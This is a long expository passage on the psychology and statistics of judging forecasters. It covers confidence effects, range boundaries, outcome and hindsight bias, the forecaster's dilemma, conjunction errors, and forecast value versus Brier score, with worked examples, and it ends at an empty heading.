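The stated probability seems to matter more before the result is known. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), Bagchi and Ince report that people find a forecaster who says 70 per cent more trustworthy than one who says 30, and believe the first has done deeper analysis. An economist who gives a recession a 30 per cent chance may therefore seem unimpressive at first, but far-sighted if the recession comes.

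### Just outside the range

Forecasts of quantities often come as ranges, and people treat the ends of a range as the boundary between a correct forecast and an incorrect one. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) gave 250 Americans two geologists' forecasts of how far lava would flow from a volcano. Both ranges centred on 30 km, but one ran from 25 to 35 km and the other from 5 to 55 km. Before hearing the result, 88 per cent of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87 per cent thought that geologist had the more advanced models. Afterwards, they rated the geologist with the wide range as more correct. A flow of 55 km, at the edge of the wide range, lowered that geologist's rating no more than a flow of 45 km did, but a flow of 65 km clearly lowered it.

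Stating the probabilities did not remove the effect. In a second experiment, one geologist gave a 50 per cent chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km from a river, and another gave a 90 per cent chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. A single geologist could believe both statements, and a 50 per cent range should miss half the time. But when the flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, participants rated the narrow forecast's correctness at 3.17 out of 7 on average and the wide one's at 6.06.

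Whether the range included the outcome mattered more to students than how close the best guess was. In a third experiment, some Norwegian students read a forecast of 5 to 7 km, with 6 as the most likely value, and others read one of 2 to 8 km, with 5 as the most likely. The flood reached 8 km. The narrow forecast had the closer best guess, but students rated the wide one as more correct. Students with higher numeracy scores rated the two even further apart. In Yeung's experiment with the analysts, by contrast, people who did better on a numeracy test were less likely to be swayed by the wording. Numeracy may help people see that two statements are equivalent without giving them any reason to doubt that a forecast covering the outcome was correct.

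Teigen and colleagues also compared a forecast that a lake would rise by 40 cm with a forecast of 20 to 60 cm. People gave the forecaster who said 40 cm lower ratings the further the actual rise was from that figure. They rated the forecaster who gave the range much the same for correctness and expertise whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and lower only when it rose by 70 cm. Softer wording removed this sharp cutoff, as people still thought a forecast that the lake "can" rise by 60 cm was fairly accurate after a rise of 70 cm.

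Teigen and colleagues leave open whether any of this is an error. One flood is not enough to judge whether a 50 per cent range was well chosen, and researchers also count outcomes inside a range as hits when they test calibration. People also answer differently when asked which forecast they prefer. Teigen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Foster (1995) in which participants learned that the air distance from Chicago to New York is 713 miles. Ninety per cent preferred an incorrect estimate of 730 to 780 miles to a correct but nearly useless one of 700 to 1,500. A wide range can therefore count for or against a forecaster, depending on whether the audience wants a correct statement or an informative one.

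### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing the result also changes how people judge the thinking behind a forecast or decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and was expected to add five years to his life, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated the decision as better in a version where the man survived than in one where he died, although both versions gave the same risk and reasons for operating.

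Baron and Hershey found similar effects in five studies, some about gambles for money. A good result made the decision-maker seem more competent and made students more willing to let that person decide for them. When asked, students said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of the five studies online in 2023 and again found outcome bias. An outcome can be fair evidence about a judgement when the judge may have known more than the audience, but these students understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had.

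Hindsight bias affects a different judgement, which is how likely the event seemed beforehand. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, had people read about an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four endings had been. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average of 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. People did not notice that knowing the ending influenced their answers, and it still did when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known it.

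Either bias, or both, can harm a forecaster's reputation. Suppose an analyst gives a takeover a 30 per cent chance and it goes through. A client with hindsight bias comes to believe that the takeover was always likely, perhaps a 60 per cent chance, and blames the analyst for missing the signs. A client with outcome bias may still agree that 30 per cent was reasonable at the time but think less of the analyst. Clients can protect themselves from hindsight bias by writing down their own estimates in advance. This will not prevent outcome bias, which the students who judged the heart operation showed even though they had been given the 8 per cent figure.

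Neither bias explains Yeung's results, because readers of both wordings knew the same outcome. If hindsight had made B's victory seem inevitable, it should have counted equally against a 70 per cent chance for A and a 30 per cent chance for B.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People who grade each forecast correctly can still misjudge forecasters if they look only at certain occasions. After a crash, a flood or a surprising election, journalists ask who predicted it, but they seldom ask who wrongly predicted a crash in a quiet year. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that judging forecasts only after extreme events can discredit skilful forecasters.

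Suppose an event happens on 10 of every 100 occasions. One forecaster always gives it a 10 per cent chance, and an alarmist always gives it 90 per cent.

| Occasions | Brier score for always saying 10 per cent | Brier score for always saying 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 when it happens | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| The 90 when it does not | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All 100 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Over all 100 occasions, the alarmist does far worse than somebody who always says 50 per cent and scores 0.25. But whenever the event occurs, the alarmist looks almost perfect and the calibrated forecaster looks hopeless, so an audience that pays attention only then will prefer the alarmist.

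The Brier score stops being proper when people ignore the occasions on which the event fails to happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p normally has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Ignoring those occasions removes the second term, and the remaining q(1 − p)² is lowest at p = 100 per cent whatever the forecaster believes. The forecaster must then choose between an honest forecast and a good reputation.

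*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes how financial doomsayers benefit when people ask only whether a forecast came true. While the economy does well, nobody remembers that they predicted a crisis. If a crisis comes, they can expect television interviews, well-paid contracts and book sales.

Managers can make the same mistake even when they aren't drawn to dramatic events. A supermarket might stock 1,000 products that each sell an average of 10 items a day, and correctly forecast 10 for each. If the daily variation is pure chance and follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, about 50 of the products will sell 16 or more items on any given day, and nearly 70 will sell five or fewer. A manager who checks that day's best sellers will find that the forecast was too low for every one of them, while one who checks the worst sellers will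 find that it was too high. Tichy points out that any sensible forecast must have been too high for products that sold nothing, since no one can predict negative sales.

The remedy is to sort the record by forecast. The manager should take all the products for which the forecast was 10 and see whether their sales averaged 10. For the alarmist, this means counting how often the event followed a 90 per cent forecast, which was one time in ten. Tichy admits that many practitioners find it more natural to start from what happened, because outcomes seem more real than forecasts.

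People may have good reason to care most about extreme events, and there is a way to emphasise them without rewarding exaggeration. For a quantity such as rainfall, a forecaster can give the probability F(x) that no more than x millimetres will fall, for every value of x. If y is the amount that falls, a weighted form of the continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the rainfall was x or less and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast that rainfall will stay at or below x. The weight w(x) can be large for the amounts that cause floods and small for drizzle. Dry days still count, so someone who predicts a flood every day pays for it. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) presents software for calculating scores of this kind, which let users target the outcomes that interest them.

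### Why television forecasters overstated the chance of rain

Weather forecasters face a mild form of this dilemma every day. People who get soaked after hearing that rain was unlikely will blame the forecaster, while those who carry an umbrella on a dry day probably won't. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician and journalist Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, an American television network, forecast a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 per cent of the time. A vice president told Silver that the network would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased. Some local stations exaggerated more. When television forecasters in Kansas City said that rain was 100 per cent certain, it stayed dry about a third of the time.

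The algebra of the forecaster's dilemma can show how lopsided the blame would have to be to justify such numbers. Suppose that the audience gives errors on wet days w times as much weight as errors on dry days. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is q then gets the best expected Brier score by stating

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If w is 1, the best answer is q. If w is 4.75, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5 per cent does best to say 20 per cent. The Weather Channel's figures could therefore be explained by an audience that minds getting wet unexpectedly nearly five times as much as carrying an umbrella needlessly.

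The Kansas City forecasts are harder to explain in this way. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 67 per cent, the formula reaches 100 only if the audience ignores dry days. But if viewers simply marked each forecast right or wrong, that forecaster would have no reason to forecast less than 100, because viewers would mark both 67 and 100 right if it rained and wrong if it did not.

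## The view that people judge the explanation, not the number

A third view of the gap between impressions and scores is that people judge a forecast by whether the forecaster's account of events makes sense, and pay little attention to the probability. Television viewers find out the next day whether it rained, but people who hear forecasts about wars, recessions or takeovers may wait years for the result. Until then, they have little to go on except the forecaster's reasons. The wish for good explanations that Yates and colleagues reported in 1996 fits this view.

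If this view is right, forecasters can make a better impression by adding details that tell a fuller story, even when those details make the forecast less likely to come true.

### Why a longer story is less likely

Suppose an analyst predicts that a company will lose its largest customer, that its share price will then fall, that a rival will make an offer, that the board will accept and that the regulator will approve the deal. Each step has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

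0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Every step is likely, yet the story will probably go wrong somewhere. A sixth step with the same chance, perhaps that the merged company moves its headquarters, brings the figure down to 26 per cent. This follows from the conjunction rule, which holds that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

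A client who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them plausible, and may assume the whole story is 80 per cent likely too. An analyst who made the same mistake and forecast the whole sequence at 80 per cent would have an expected Brier score of 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Forecasting 33 per cent would lower the expected score to 0.22, but an analyst who tells a persuasive story and then gives it a one in three chance may seem not to believe it.

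The rule applies to the events in a forecast, not to the reasons for it. If the largest customer has already left, only four uncertain steps remain and the chance of the whole sequence rises to 41 per cent. The takeover itself is more likely than this sequence because it could also happen in other ways. Listeners therefore need to separate the facts that support a forecast from the guesses that form part of it, which is hard when a speaker presents both in one smooth account.

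### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters follow the conjunction rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

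The second group gave the higher estimates, by a factor of more than three. The same thing happened when Tversky and Kahneman asked about oil consumption, and when they asked 245 students about a flood:

| Outcome | Who judged it | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Cause added | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
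| US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A break in relations would have been quite likely after an invasion, and thinking of this may have raised the forecasters' estimates for the two events combined.

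Detail has this effect mainly when it connects with the rest of the story. In another test, 115 students read about a man picked at random from a health survey. They chose whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Choosing the second option breaks the rule, but 58 per cent did so. For a different group, Tversky and Kahneman changed the second option so that another man in the survey was over 55. Only 29 per cent chose it, although each fact was as likely as before.

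Adding a motive can also make a statement seem more likely. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. He could have killed the employee for some other reason, so the added motive made the statement less probable.

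A detail can also make a claim more convincing by fitting a character. In the best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85 per cent said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. They note that a political analyst can make a scenario more appealing by adding plausible causes and typical consequences, even though each addition lowers its probability.

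### Whether people misread the question

The main objection to these results is that respondents may not have understood the statements as the researchers intended. They might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, because it appeared next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Someone who read it that way could judge the longer statement more probable without breaking any rule of probability.

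Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. When they changed the short statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of students still rated it as less likely than the statement that she was both a bank teller and active in the movement. With the original wording, 82 per cent did so on a similar question, so misreading may explain some of the answers. It cannot easily explain doctors' answers about a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Most doctors ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent made this kind of error, yet 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked said they had taken each symptom to be one of possibly several.

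Another experiment used a question without the words "and" or "probability". Students could bet on one of several sequences appearing in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with an extra green at the start, so anyone who won with it would also have won with the shorter one. But the extra green brought the mix of colours closer to what people expect from such a die, and 65 per cent of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence.

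The forecasters in Istanbul who saw the short statement had not been asked about Poland, so they could not have read it as "a break in relations without an invasion of Poland". Those who saw the longer one might have read it as asking how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded. Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of reading with the health survey. Students who broke the rule estimated, on average, that 45 per cent of men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, gave an average answer of 59 per cent. The students who broke the rule had therefore not simply answered the question about men over 55, though that question may have influenced their estimates.

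Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the forecasters who read about Poland had been given an idea that the others may not have thought of. Once they realised that an invasion could cause a break, they could reasonably have raised their estimate. The difference between the groups would then come from the others' lack of imagination rather than from bad logic. Comparing separate groups does not show which explanation is right, but either way, a forecast seems more probable to people who have been given a cause.

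The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when questions ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman's own data support part of the argument. In the health survey, 65 per cent of students broke the rule when asked for percentages, but 25 per cent did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The figure fell to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Asking about frequencies could help with forecasts of common events such as bankruptcies, but it is less clear how a listener would apply it to a single event such as a Soviet invasion of Poland.

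### Breaking an event into parts

A forecaster can also make an event seem more likely by listing the ways in which it could happen. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in 1994, explains why. It assumes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, and s(B) is the strength of the evidence for the alternative, then

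judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose the words "the company will fail" bring to mind evidence with a strength of 2, against 8 for survival. The listener puts the chance of failure at 20 per cent. An analyst then says that the company could fail because of a lawsuit, a refused loan, a lost customer or something else. The event is the same, but if the longer description raises the strength of the evidence for failure to 4, the listener raises the estimate to 33 per cent.

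Tversky and Koehler found that students estimated, on average, that 58 per cent of American deaths were from natural causes. When students judged the causes separately, they gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 to cancer and 33 to all other natural causes, which adds up to 73 per cent.

Unpacking an event into its possible causes does not always mislead listeners. The causes are alternatives, joined by "or", so naming them does not make the event less probable, and they may remind listeners of real dangers they had overlooked. Unpacking distorts judgment when it is applied to only one outcome. A client who hears four ways a company could fail, and no ways it could survive, will probably be too pessimistic.

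### Experts with one big idea

These experiments measured how probable people thought an event was, not which forecasters they admired. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, gathered evidence on the forecasters themselves. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what it meant to call them experts. In the twenty-year project that followed, the average expert did only slightly better than random guesswork, according to the publisher's summary of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*.

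In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most events with a single theory, and "foxes", who drew on several and more readily admitted exceptions. Foxes made more accurate forecasts and were less overconfident. Experts in demand with the media also tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues.

This is what we would expect if audiences choose forecasters by their explanations, because a single big idea makes a simple, connected story. A fox who gives three reasons why a government will fall and two why it may not is harder to follow and harder to fit into a short interview.

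But hedgehogs also sound surer of themselves, and under the confidence heuristic that alone would make them popular. Producers and editors choose which experts the public hears, and fame might encourage experts to overstate their case. Tetlock's finding shows that a forecaster's public standing can be a poor guide to accuracy, but not how much of that standing comes from the story and how much from the confident delivery.

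### Whether good reasons come from good forecasters

*Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025), a paper on persuasion and accuracy in geopolitical forecasts, starts from the problem faced by Cassandra, who in Greek myth could foresee the future but was not believed. Exceptionally good forecasters can make forecasts more accurate, as can combining many people's estimates, but an accurate forecast is not useful unless people believe it. The problem would be smaller if accurate forecasters also gave the most convincing reasons, since people who judged the explanation would then trust the right forecasters.

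Written reasons do contain information about skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 2,284 people who had explained their forecasts on Good Judgment Open. It ranked them by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the reasons written by the top 500 and the bottom 500.

The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47 for the worse forecasters. They used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, wrote more about the past, used less emotional language and expressed uncertainty more often. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely" were associated with good forecasters, and "it will be" and "there will be" with bad ones.

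Zong and colleagues then trained computer models to tell the two groups apart from their writing alone. The models were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Widening the groups to the top and bottom 1,000, which brought in many middling forecasters, lowered accuracy to about 65 per cent. Writing is therefore a rough guide to forecasting skill, and could be most useful for newcomers, who have no record to check.

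Other research suggests that forecasters' reasons are worth reading. Training that makes forecasters more accurate also makes their explanations more like those of the best forecasters. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) reports that the reasons people give help in combining a crowd's forecasts into one answer, even though they are rarely structured as formal arguments. A neat argument may therefore be the wrong thing to look for.

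Ordinary readers may still be unable to spot the better forecaster. The models learned from hundreds of people whose results were already known, whereas a reader of one explanation has to guess which features matter. Some of the useful features could easily put readers off. Zong and colleagues found that the better forecasters' explanations were harder to read, and a reader who mistakes confidence for knowledge will mark down an explanation that includes "it seems unlikely". Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) allowed for the possibility that human readers notice something useful by giving their model other people's evaluations, along with the forecasters' wording and psychological traits. Their data were 1,530 predictions with written reasons from a geopolitical forecasting contest.

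In political argument, at least, what readers find persuasive overlaps with the signs of forecasting skill. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports that people were somewhat more persuaded by longer arguments and by writers who were more intellectually humble, meaning readier to accept that they might be wrong. Writers who identified strongly with a party were less persuasive. These readers were not judging forecasts, but the same preferences would lead them to favour Tetlock's foxes over his hedgehogs.

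Explanations sometimes hardly change people's minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term dangers to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Its 169 participants included experts in these subjects and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

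If people simply favoured the best explanation they heard, four months of exchanging arguments should have brought the two groups closer together. The participants may instead have judged each explanation by how well it fitted what they already believed. If so, a forecaster with a good story will mostly win over listeners who were already inclined to agree.

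## The view that people are right to want more than a good score

Some of the gap between people's impressions and Brier scores may arise because people sensibly judge forecasts by whether they can act on them. Someone who consults a forecaster usually has a decision to make and needs an answer precise enough to guide it. The explanations so far leave out this possibility because they are based on the assumption that the Brier score is the right standard.

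### What a forecast is worth

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing users' decisions. This is why Murphy separated a forecast's value from its quality. The daily 30 per cent forecast in the rainy town has little value despite its perfect calibration, because it gives nobody a reason to act differently from one day to the next.

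A forecast's value depends on the probability at which a user would act. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60 per cent. Such a threshold could come from the costs. If cancelling a display costs $60,000 and a storm during one costs $100,000, cancelling pays only when a storm is more than 60 per cent likely.

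Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters cover the same 100 evenings, 26 of them stormy. The table compares the value of their forecasts to the city and to a concert promoter. The promoter loses $30,000 by cancelling a concert and $100,000 if a storm hits one that goes ahead, and so cancels when the forecast chance of a storm is above 30 per cent.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
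| Forecasts | 50% on 40 evenings, 10% on 60 | 80% on 10 evenings, 20% on 90 |
| Storms in each group | 20 and 6 | 8 and 18 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| City's saving, compared with never cancelling | nothing | $200,000 |
| Promoter's saving, compared with never cancelling | $800,000 | $500,000 |

The first forecaster has the better Brier score but never gives a probability above 60 per cent, and so never helps the city. A city official is therefore right to prefer the second forecaster. Murphy noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that a forecast with higher quality on a single measure may even have lower value.

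The Brier score does measure value, but for an average user. Suppose that a user with threshold t loses t by acting when nothing happens, and 1 − t by failing to act when the event occurs. If the event does not happen, a forecast of p has misled everyone whose threshold is below p. Adding up their losses over all thresholds, and doubling the total, gives

2 ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p².

If the event does happen, the forecast has misled everyone whose threshold is above p, and the same calculation gives

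2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)².

The Brier score suits someone who is equally likely to face any threshold, meaning the forecast probability at which they would act, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100 per cent. A city with only one threshold has no reason to care how well forecasts perform at the others.

This is also an argument for counting right calls. A client who buys every stock that is more likely to rise than fall has a threshold of 50 per cent, and needs to know only whether the forecast is above or below that. Loveday and colleagues list the misclassification rate, the share of calls that were wrong, among the proper scores. This score does not penalise exaggeration, but a forecaster cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. A client who buys the same amount each time would earn the same by following either of the advisers with ten stocks, and can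 reasonably call them equal.

The advisers are no longer equal if the client bets more when an adviser sounds surer. Suppose that each stock is an even-money bet and that the client stakes the share of their money that would make it grow fastest if the adviser's probability, p, were true. That share is 2p − 1, which is 40 per cent for a forecast of 70 per cent and 90 per cent for a forecast of 95 per cent. After seven wins and three losses, the cautious adviser's client has 2.3 times the original sum, and the bolder adviser's client has 9 per cent of it.

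Forecasters who try to be useful to one group can mislead another. Over most of tropical Australia in summer, the national weather bureau's forecasters raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30 per cent whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34 per cent, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. This may help people who only glance at the icon. But someone who acts when the chance of a thunderstorm reaches 25 per cent may be relying on a number that the forecaster does not believe, and such a forecast lacks what Murphy called consistency.

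### Precise answers that miss

A more precise answer can also be more useful but less likely to be right. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, imagine being asked when you will arrive for dinner. "Between 5 and 8" is more likely to be right than "5:30ish", but "5:30ish" is more useful to the cook.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had participants in three studies rank estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants learned that the answer was 159 and compared two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Although only the second contained the answer, 90 per cent preferred the first.

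Their model adds a penalty for error to a penalty for vagueness. If t is the true answer, m the middle of the range and g its width, it can be written as

penalty = |t − m| / g + k log g,

where k is the weight that the listener puts on precision. Dividing the error by the width means that a miss counts for more when the speaker claimed to be precise. For the range of 140 to 150, the first term is 14/10, or 1.4. For 50 to 300 it is 16/250, or 0.06. But the logarithms of the widths are 2.3 and 5.5, so any listener with a k above about 0.42 will prefer the narrow range.

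The model rewards precision only up to a point. The midpoints of the ranges 120 to 140 and 130 to 132 are about equally far from 159, but the first term is 1.45 for the wider range and 14 for the narrower one. A listener would prefer the narrower range only if their k were above 5.

Some proper scores can also favour a narrow range that misses the answer over a wide one that contains it. The interval score, a standard proper score for ranges, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the answer falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the answer to the nearer end of the range, multiplied by 2/(1 − c), where c is the speaker's claimed confidence. If both United Nations estimates were 50 per cent ranges, the narrow one would score 10 + 4 × 9 = 46 and the wide one 250. If they were 95 per cent ranges, the narrow one would score 370, which is worse than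 the wide one's 250. The participants' preference is therefore sound if they took the ranges as rough guesses, but not if they took them as near-guarantees.

Most ranges that people give are rough guesses, even when they are supposed to be almost certain to contain the answer. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95 per cent sure contained the answers to 42 general knowledge questions. Only 43 per cent of the ranges did. The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95 per cent. At that width, a guess that the United States had between 200 and 260 million people would become a range from below zero to 740 million.

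The widths were still informative, because people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, with an average correlation of 0.76. The typical error was about the same size as the range, so a listener who hears "140 to 150" can reasonably take it to mean "about 145, perhaps off by ten or more."

In a comment on Dorst and Mandelkern's article, one reader objected that people may rarely need 90 per cent ranges in daily life, but should still widen their answers when a researcher asks for one. This is a fair criticism of the people who give the ranges, but less so of listeners, who have to interpret the ranges they are given.

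### When a wrong prediction beats a right one

People can also have good reason to be impressed by a bold prediction that fails. In *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones*, McKenzie and Amin (2002) asked 105 students to imagine two classmates predicting the height of the next person to enter the room. One said under 6 feet 8 inches and the other said over. The next person was 6 feet 7. Among students who did not have to explain their choice, 56 per cent thought the classmate who said "over" was the better predictor. When the cutoff was 5 feet 8 and the person was 5 feet 7, few chose the classmate whose prediction was wrong.

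In a second experiment, 113 students judged two theories of earthquakes. The average earthquake in the area had a magnitude of 2.0, and only one in 1,000 exceeded 6.0. One theory predicted that the day's earthquake would exceed 6.0, and the other predicted that it would not. The earthquake measured 5.9. Again, more than half (54 per cent) of the students who did not have to explain themselves thought the theory with the wrong prediction was more likely to be true.

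The correct prediction was weak evidence, because someone who knew nothing about earthquakes could have made it and been right 999 times in 1,000. The wrong prediction came close to a very unusual result. To compare the theories properly, we need to know how probable each one made a magnitude 5.9 earthquake.

McKenzie and Amin consider a case where the bold theory gives about a 69 per cent chance to magnitudes above 6.0, and the timid theory gives about a 98 per cent chance to magnitudes below 6.0. If each theory spreads its probability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the bold theory's curve is centred on 6.5 and the timid theory's on 4.0. At 5.9 the curves have heights of 0.333 and 0.066, so the result was about five times as likely under the bold theory, even though that theory's prediction was wrong.

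This depends on the timid theory making the more confident prediction. If it gave only a 69 per cent chance to magnitudes below 6.0, its curve would be centred on 5.5 and have a height of 0.368 at 5.9, which would put it slightly ahead. McKenzie and Amin therefore asked 126 people which classmate was more confident about the next person's height. For the 6 feet 8 predictions, 52 per cent named the classmate who had said "under", 17 per cent named the one who had said "over", and the rest thought them equally confident.

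The same reasoning can justify preferring narrow ranges. In another of Yaniv and Foster's questions, one person estimated US federal spending on education at $20 billion to $40 billion and another at $18 billion to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, and most participants preferred the second estimate. If such ranges contain the answer about 42 per cent of the time, as McKenzie and Amin assume, and a bell curve is fitted to each range, the true figure is about 1.7 times as likely under the narrow estimate as under the wide one.

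McKenzie and Amin say only that the students' choices could be sound, not that the students reasoned this way. Their argument also works only when the bold prediction is nearly right. An earthquake measuring 2.0 would have been more than 3,000 times as likely under the timid theory as under the bold one. Many forecasts can't be nearly right, because they concern events that either happen or don't, such as a takeover. An audience that admires boldness after any kind of failure rewards the financial doomsayers Tichy describes.

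### How much one outcome should count

Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that outcomes are evidence about whether a forecast was reasonable, though it may seem unfair to think less of a forecaster because an event turned out badly. In Bronfman's example, a fan considers whether a fictional basketball star called LeBron Jones will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. After weighing the salaries, the teams and the star's loyalties, the fan concludes that the evidence favours Cleveland but isn't certain of having weighed it correctly, and the star then chooses Miami.

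Bronfman's argument has two main steps. First, the fan should think Cleveland more likely if the evidence really favours it than if it does not, just as the fan would after learning that an expert with the same evidence expected Cleveland. Second, a result is evidence for whichever of two rival hypotheses makes it more likely. The move to Miami is therefore some evidence that the fan misjudged the evidence available at the time.

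The obvious objection is that good evidence sometimes misleads and unlikely things happen. Bronfman replies with the example of a coin that may be fair or may have heads on both sides. If it lands heads ten times in a row, someone with good reason to think it fair may still think so, but must admit that the result is evidence against that belief. The argument does not apply when there is no doubt about what the evidence supports. The students who judged the heart operation knew the risk, so the argument does little to excuse them.

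Bronfman does not say how strong this evidence is, but the logarithmic score gives an answer. Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and another gives it 60, and the event happens. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each forecaster made the result, is

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

The event happened, so the ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in favour of the bolder one. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, which is the difference between their logarithmic scores of 0.51 and 0.11 before rounding. Suppose one of the two probabilities is right and a listener began with no idea which. The listener should now put a 60 per cent chance on the bolder forecaster being right. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.1, or 4, in favour of the cautious forecaster, and the listener should have given that forecaster an 80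 per cent chance.

Outcome bias is changing one's mind about a forecast by more than the outcome justifies. For example, an analyst gives a takeover a 30 per cent chance. A client is 80 per cent sure that this is the right reading of the evidence, and thinks that otherwise the right figure is 60 per cent. The takeover then goes through. That outcome was twice as likely if the right figure was 60 per cent, so the client's confidence in the analyst's reading should fall from 80 to 67 per cent. A client who instead decides that the analyst probably misread the evidence has overreacted.

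With several independent events, the ratios multiply and the differences in logarithmic score add. For the two advisers with ten stocks, seven right calls and three wrong ones are about 25 times as likely under the cautious adviser's probabilities as under the bolder adviser's.

### Paying for a chance to be exactly right

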